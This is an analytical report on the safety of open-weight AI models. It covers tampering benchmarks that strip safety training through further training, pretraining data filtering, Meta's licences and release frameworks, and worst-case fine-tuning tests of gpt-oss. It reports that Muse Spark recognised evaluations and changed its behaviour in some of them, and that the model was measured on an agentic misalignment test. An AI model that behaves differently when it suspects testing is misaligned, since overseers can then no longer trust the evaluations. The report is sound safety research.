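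In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) widened the test to nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. They counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher marks for compliant, specific and convincing answers. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored only about 18% on general ability even before tampering, compared with 45% for the ordinary model.

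The defences did better when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack and tuned the defence for it. In that test, a version of TAR cut the Llama 3 chat model's harmfulness score from 0.39 to 0.22. Such a defence might protect against accidental loss of safety training or a half-hearted attempt to remove it. Making removal harder does less against determined people, since anyone who succeeds can share the altered model.

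The Llama 3 chat models also tended to be slightly more harmful after tampering than the pretrained ones. They refused about as often, but their answers to harmful requests were better. Tampering seems to remove the caution that Meta trained into the model and leave much of the helpfulness.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Further training can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned, so an attacker has to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Some learned from ordinary data and others from data without material related to biological threats.

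The filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a blocklist compiled with a Llama 3.3 model. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further review. A small classifier then reads the rest and decides which to drop. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining data. In the last phase of pretraining, which used more instructive and specialised text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%.

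The filtered models scored at chance on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On multiple-choice questions they did somewhat better, and circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more. Circuit breaking is applied after pretraining and trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

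The filtered models differed most from the others when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge either, although it soon undid circuit breaking.

That training still amounts to less than 0.1% of the tokens in the original pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The dataset and questions they used cost their creators more than $200,000, even though they cover fairly harmless related science, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. It is unknown how that effort relates to an attack's success.

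The experiment was also limited in scope. The models were small, less capable than other open models of their size, and had no chat training. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm. Biology may be easy to separate from other subjects. Much of what helps a hacker is ordinary programming knowledge, so filtering it out would probably damage a coding model more.

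### Meta's choices about pretraining data

Meta decided to do little filtering of Llama 2's pretraining data. It left out some sites with large amounts of personal information, but Touvron and colleagues report no further filtering, so that the model would be more widely usable. They gave the example of detecting hate speech, which is harder for a model that has seen little of it. They also worried that heavy filtering could accidentally erase some demographic groups from the data.

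Later research partly supports Meta's reasons for keeping harmful text in Llama 2's training data. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between knowledge, such as how to alter a virus, and tendencies, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with any request. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources, but a tendency needs no special facts. Two other teams found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less robust to attacks after safety training, and O'Brien's team found that it didn't reliably protect models against further training. Meta therefore probably gave up little protection against hate speech by keeping the data, but for weapons science it gave up what now looks like the most durable safeguard available. The evidence for this came two years later, however, and Llama 2 was much weaker than today's models.

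Meta has filtered more since then. The Llama Team reports that for Llama 3 it removed data from sites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information, from domains ranked as harmful under Meta's safety guidelines, and from known adult sites. Most of this filtering concerns the model's tendencies and people's privacy, and the team describes no filter for weapons-related science. When Meta announced Llama 4, it mentioned data filtering only in general terms. O'Brien and colleagues list Meta among several developers that had mentioned filtering by 2025 without detailing what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

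Meta credits part of Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtering its training data. That filtering matters more now that a version of the model is open. A downloader can leave out the surrounding guardrails and train away the refusals, but can't easily restore documents the model never saw. How much protection this gives depends on what Meta removed.

### Information supplied at run time

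Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information that a user pastes into the prompt or that the model looks up, and the move to agents widens this gap. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without its abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

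Circuit breaking helped here because models trained with it often failed to use the abstract, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. But circuit breaking is a change to the weights like any other, and no model withstood further training combined with supplied text.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Someone who can find a dangerous paper can read it without a model, so the model may add little. Its help matters more to a novice who doesn't know what to look for or can't follow the paper. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that experts search the web for answers in their field better than laypeople do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be poor at researching the subjects left out of its training data, even with a search tool. Nobody appears to have tested this directly on large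 models. The same paper describes durable safeguards against information supplied at run time as "unaddressed".

*Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes altering a model before release so that later training can't teach it a chosen ability, even with data unrelated to what the developer used, without affecting normal use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that suppressing knowledge after pretraining tends to hide it rather than remove it, and that a capable model can regain even truly removed knowledge from information in its prompt. It considers mathematically verifiable limits on a model's behaviour promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on a frontier-sized model.

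## Meta's case for releasing weights

Meta knows that people can retrain the models it releases. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's April 2026 policy on the most dangerous capabilities, counts those people among the adversaries it should consider before an open release. Meta argues that deployers share responsibility for safety, that open models add little risk and prevent a few companies from controlling AI, and that its own tests should stop it from releasing a truly dangerous model.

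### Responsibility passes to the deployer

A deployer knows who its users are and what its product is for, which Meta can't know about a downloaded model. A children's homework app and a tool for crime novelists need different rules about violence. Meta (2024) told the US government that safeguards such as Llama Guard make the overall system safer when developers combine them with its models. It also acknowledged "a risk/reward tradeoff" in releasing AI and described its approach as "not dogmatic".

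The Llama licences put most of the legal risk on the deployer. Users accept the models as they are, take on the risks of using them, and agree to protect Meta from third-party claims over that use. A company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out needs separate permission from Meta.

The acceptable use policy prohibits, among other things, terrorism, child exploitation, malware, fraud, unlicensed medical or legal practice, and work on weapons. Deployers must also tell their users about known dangers of the system. With Llama 3.2, in September 2024, Meta added a ban on deliberately removing safety measures. None of these terms requires a deployer to run a filter.

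Meta's advice on running a model safely is in its Responsible Use Guide. *Responsible Use*, an assessment by the US think tank New America, calls the guide a good discussion of what developers should consider but "somewhat frustratingly inspecific". It suggests that Meta work through hypothetical uses and point readers to the relevant technical documents. Much of the guide covers ways for users to report problems, which the assessment takes as a sign that things can go wrong even after careful preparation.

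Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many self-hosted models run with filters, and download counts for the filters don't show it. The default setup is a better clue. The compressed version of Muse Glimmer had about 137,000 downloads in a month, and its download page gives commands for starting the model in several programs. None of the commands starts a filter, and the one for the agent program OpenClaw includes the option "--accept-risk". Meta recommends additional guardrails much further down the page, so anyone who copies the first command that works will probably run the model without them.

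Meta has had little success enforcing the terms against people it has no relationship with. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no way to take the model back. Days later it exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use. People also openly share Llama models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", although Meta's newer policies prohibit removing the safeguards.

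Meta gave up even this limited legal control with Muse Glimmer, which it released under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence covers matters such as copyright notices and patents and doesn't restrict what people use the software for. The model card rules out illegal uses and uses that the licence prohibits, so the second restriction adds almost nothing in practice. The card also makes deployers responsible for protecting users under 18 and asks developers to run their own safety tests.

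Muse Spark Open has a stricter licence, but its best-known restriction is commercial. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months must sign a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model through an API. Meta could use these agreements to require filters from the larger hosting companies, but the article mentions no such requirement. The agreements would not affect someone who runs the model at home.

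A developer can't pass on all of its legal duties either. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models. Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it planned to open the weights.

Sharing responsibility works best with businesses that have customers and a reputation to protect, most of which would have been careful anyway. It does little to stop people who download a model to misuse it, so Meta also has to show that they gain little from an open model.

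### Little added risk, and power in more hands

Zuckerberg made this argument most fully in an open letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He compared AI models to operating systems. Companies once sold closed versions of Unix, but the open alternative, Linux, eventually became the standard. He wrote that developers want to adapt models, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta could give its models away because it didn't make money by selling access to them.

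Zuckerberg distinguished accidental harm from deliberate misuse. He argued that openness reduces accidents because many people can examine the model. For misuse, he thought developers should ask whether a model helps someone do more than they could with a search engine. He also expected large institutions with more computing power to use open models to keep small groups of attackers in check. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) also argues that open release gives more people access to AI's opportunities and guards against the concentration of power.

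LeCun agreed with Meta about openness even though he disagreed with its reliance on language models. He told Fridman in March 2024 that concentration of power through proprietary AI was a bigger danger than any other, because a few companies would control most of the information people see. He also said that a language model would not help anyone build a biological weapon if they already had a search engine and a library, because instructions were easy to find and the practical work was the hard part.

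Researchers have learned a great deal from Llama's open weights, which supports the claim about scrutiny. Qi and colleagues showed how shallow Llama 2's safety training was by comparing the chat model's token probabilities with the pretrained model's, which they could do only because both models were available to download. But others can use the same access to exploit that weakness.

In June 2023, after the first Llama model leaked beyond the researchers Meta had approved, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg. They questioned whether Meta had considered the consequences of distributing it so widely. Another objection is that a cheap API with fine-tuning would give developers many of the same benefits as open weights while letting Meta stop abuse. But an API wouldn't give them a model that works offline or that no supplier can withdraw.

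Meta's tests have since weakened the claim about search engines. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would materially help someone cause a chemical or biological catastrophe. Zuckerberg and LeCun were talking about much weaker models in 2024, so their conclusion doesn't carry over to Muse Spark.

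The harm that an open release adds also depends on what people can already download. Meta tested Muse Spark and three open models, which it did not name, on the steps that usually stop an attacker. A higher score means the model is more capable and so more dangerous:

| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
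| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A was more capable than Muse Spark on biological threats, equal on operations and less capable on chemical threats. Releasing Muse Spark's weights would therefore have added little capability on the biological and operations tests, at least for people able to run model A.

Meta's tests of Muse Glimmer point the same way. They include Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The next table puts those results beside Muse Spark's on the same benchmarks, which measure scientific knowledge and the ability to solve problems in laboratory work:

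| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| HPCT | 52.3% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| VCT | 37.0% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 81.9% | 87.3% |

Kimi K3 scored higher than Muse Spark on three of the six benchmarks and lower on the other three. Since Meta rated Muse Spark high risk without safeguards, a model that deserves a similar rating may already be available to anyone. But these benchmarks were only part of the evidence for Muse Spark's rating, and Kimi K3 might do worse on the rest.

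The weakness of this comparison is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the best one before it, each developer can fairly say it has added little, but after ten releases the best open model is 63% more dangerous than at the start. To limit the total risk, a developer would need a fixed standard as well as a comparison with its rivals.

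The idea that powerful institutions will keep attackers in check is also uncertain, because it assumes that defenders benefit at least as much as attackers when both have the same model. For a model with strong hacking abilities, Meta plans to study which side gains more and to consider giving special access to defenders such as major software providers. Meta can give defenders this head start only while it controls access to the model, so its policy doesn't assume that equal access favours defenders.

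Meta limits how much power it spreads by keeping some of its models closed. In July 2025, according to The Decoder, Zuckerberg became more cautious about open source and seemed not to plan to release Meta's most advanced AI. When Muse Spark came out the following April, Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because outside developers could use it only through a private preview. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and six months later it opened one, Muse Spark Open. It has still kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, for itself.

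Zuckerberg returned to the subject in an essay of more than 6,000 words on 10 August 2026, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had asked the US government for help against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. Zuckerberg defended distillation, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports his view that people should remain free to learn from whatever they can see. He also wanted lower barriers for US open-weight models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

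Meta has a commercial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. Fortune (2026) notes that the Llama models gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry while its rivals earned more by selling access. DeepSeek, however, releases its models under permissive licences with no revenue limit for companies that host them. By Zuckerberg's measure of who can use and sell a model freely, DeepSeek spreads power more widely than Meta does with Muse Spark Open.

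### How the release threshold changed

If some models could be too dangerous to release, Meta needs a rule for recognising them. It published its first one, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, and Meta described it then as a first iteration that it expected to update. The second version came on 7 April 2026 under the name Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The required response changed at every level:

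| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous", and in one respect it is more rigorous. Previously, a model reached the upper levels mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the attack depended on the model. Now a model reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to one, a standard that is easier to meet. Meta also added loss of control over AI systems to the existing categories of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and promised to publish a report on the risks of each frontier release.

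The responses became more permissive, though by less than the labels suggest. In 2025 Meta already intended to reduce the risk of a high-risk model to a moderate level before releasing it. The new wording makes release with safeguards the normal outcome. That may be reasonable for a model on Meta's servers, where Meta can monitor users and repair the safeguards. For open weights, whether it is reasonable depends on how hard Meta tries to break the safeguards before release.

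On paper, Meta sets a demanding standard. It assigns an initial risk level before applying safeguards, usually by testing a version of the model without them. It may also train the model not to refuse, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. If Meta is considering an open release, it also trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. It then tests the safeguards against the attackers each kind of release makes possible. For a hosted model, these are people with API access who try jailbreaks. For open weights, they also include people who continue the training.

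For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves at least 75% in any category moves on to realistic attacks and counts as high risk until those tests are finished. A model with a 13% chance of success on each attempt would reach 75%, assuming the attempts are independent. This makes the first test sensitive, as Meta intended, but a model can be lowered to moderate risk if it fails the realistic attacks.

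Some of the other limits are much looser. For biological weapons, for example, Meta would accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. An attacker could then succeed up to 60% of the time. At that rate, if attempts were independent, three would give the attacker a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Meta says it may raise the requirement for more capable models or riskier releases.

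Meta's example limit for misaligned behaviour by agents is a rate of 50% on a test called Agentic Misalignment. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Muse Spark launched the day after the date on the framework, so Meta may well have known the model's score when it chose the limit. Meta describes its example limits as illustrative and open to revision, and says it weighs them with other evidence.

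Decisions about a release rest with Wang, the chief AI officer, or with the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him. Wang also leads the development of the models, so he has an interest in releasing them. In August, according to eWeek, Meta said it would give its independent board of directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases. This could reduce the conflict of interest if the directors have their own technical advice.

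By October Meta had renamed the policy again, to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta announced that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds for release but did not list them in the announcement.

### Muse Spark and its safeguards

Meta applied the policy to Muse Spark, a hosted model. It rated the model's chemical and biological risk high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them, and its cyberattack and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower. Muse Spark was clearly weaker than its rivals at cyberattacks. It completed none of the complex scenarios on one benchmark, while GPT-5.4 completed 11% on an earlier version of that benchmark.

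Three kinds of safeguard lowered the chemical and biological rating. Muse Spark refused dangerous requests, and Meta detected and deterred people who kept making them and monitored for suspicious behaviour over longer periods. On BioTIER, the system refused or answered safely 98% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta measured this on the deployed system with its surrounding protections, not on the model alone.

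The protection was weaker against persistent attackers. On a broader test of content violations, attackers who adapted their prompts over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model the group had examined. Meta found signs that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision.

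So the lower rating applies to Muse Spark with its safeguards on and Meta running it. That was the right test in April, because nobody outside Meta had the weights. But the rating is weak evidence about an open version, because two of the three safeguards require someone to monitor users, and further training could remove the third.

Meta (2026) used the same approach for Muse Spark 1.1 in July. It reported that layers of safeguards had reduced the risk in every category to moderate or lower, and released the model on that basis.

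### Muse Glimmer and its lack of capability

Meta justified releasing Glimmer differently, arguing that the model was too weak to add much risk. Its chemistry and biology scores were close to those of other models its size and lower than Kimi K3's on every benchmark in the table. Meta also ran its tests of the steps that usually stop an attacker and again rated the risk moderate or lower.

A rating like this suits open weights better than one that depends on refusals. If Glimmer can't give much help with a weapon, removing its safety training won't change that. Further training could still add knowledge, but Meta describes no test of the model with its safeguards removed or after training on dangerous subjects. The framework didn't require such a test because Glimmer did not count as frontier AI.

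Meta's conclusions about Glimmer's cyberattack and loss-of-control risks are less direct, since it inferred them from the results for the stronger Muse Spark. Under the framework, how much testing a model needs depends on how it will be released, and testing for an open release should include extra training to bring out hacking abilities. Muse Spark was rated for a closed release. The gap between the two models may be wide enough for the inference to hold, but Meta did not measure how much Glimmer improves with such training.

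### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had tried a more direct approach a year earlier. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, it trained the larger model, with roughly 120 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the work.

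For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with web browsing. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. They then compared the altered model with other open and closed models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology but was not a major advance. OpenAI released it partly because of these results.

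The test is limited because OpenAI chose the training methods and judged the results, and because attackers may later find better methods or connect the model to new tools. The comparison with other open models also has the rising baseline problem. But OpenAI measured how dangerous a model becomes when a skilled adversary has the weights, which is what an open release should be tested for under Meta's framework.

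### Muse Spark Open

It is much harder to justify releasing Muse Spark Open on the grounds that the model is weak. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta calls it the most capable US open-weight model to date. It comes from Muse Spark 1.2, a successor to the model that Meta rated high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. If version 1.2 would get the same rating, Meta needed safeguards that keep working after release without monitoring users.

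The announcement mentions "additional safety post-training" and reports strong safeguards in the risk categories Meta measured. It doesn't say whether Meta rated the model before or after an attempt to remove those safeguards, what the rating is without them, or whether Meta trained the model on dangerous subjects, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

| Model | Release | Chemical and biological risk without safeguards | Basis for release | Tested after hostile retraining? |
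|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | closed | high | refusals and monitoring | not needed for a closed release |
| Muse Glimmer | open | moderate or lower | limited capability | none described |
| gpt-oss (larger model) | open | below OpenAI's high threshold | limited capability | yes, by OpenAI |
| Muse Spark Open | open | not stated in the announcement | met Meta's thresholds | not stated in the announcement |

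Filtering the pretraining data could have left the model without some of the most dangerous knowledge, and the model's size makes it more expensive to retrain than the small models in most published experiments. However, Meta says that two Mac Studio computers can run the model, and the company points developers to software for training it further. Developers can also rent the hardware, so cost alone wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

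When Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, it promised a full evaluation report "soon". Its report on the first Muse Spark is dated 20 days after that model's launch, but that model was hosted, so Meta could have changed or withdrawn it in the meantime. Meta can't do that with copies of Muse Spark Open that people have already downloaded, even if the report shows a serious problem.
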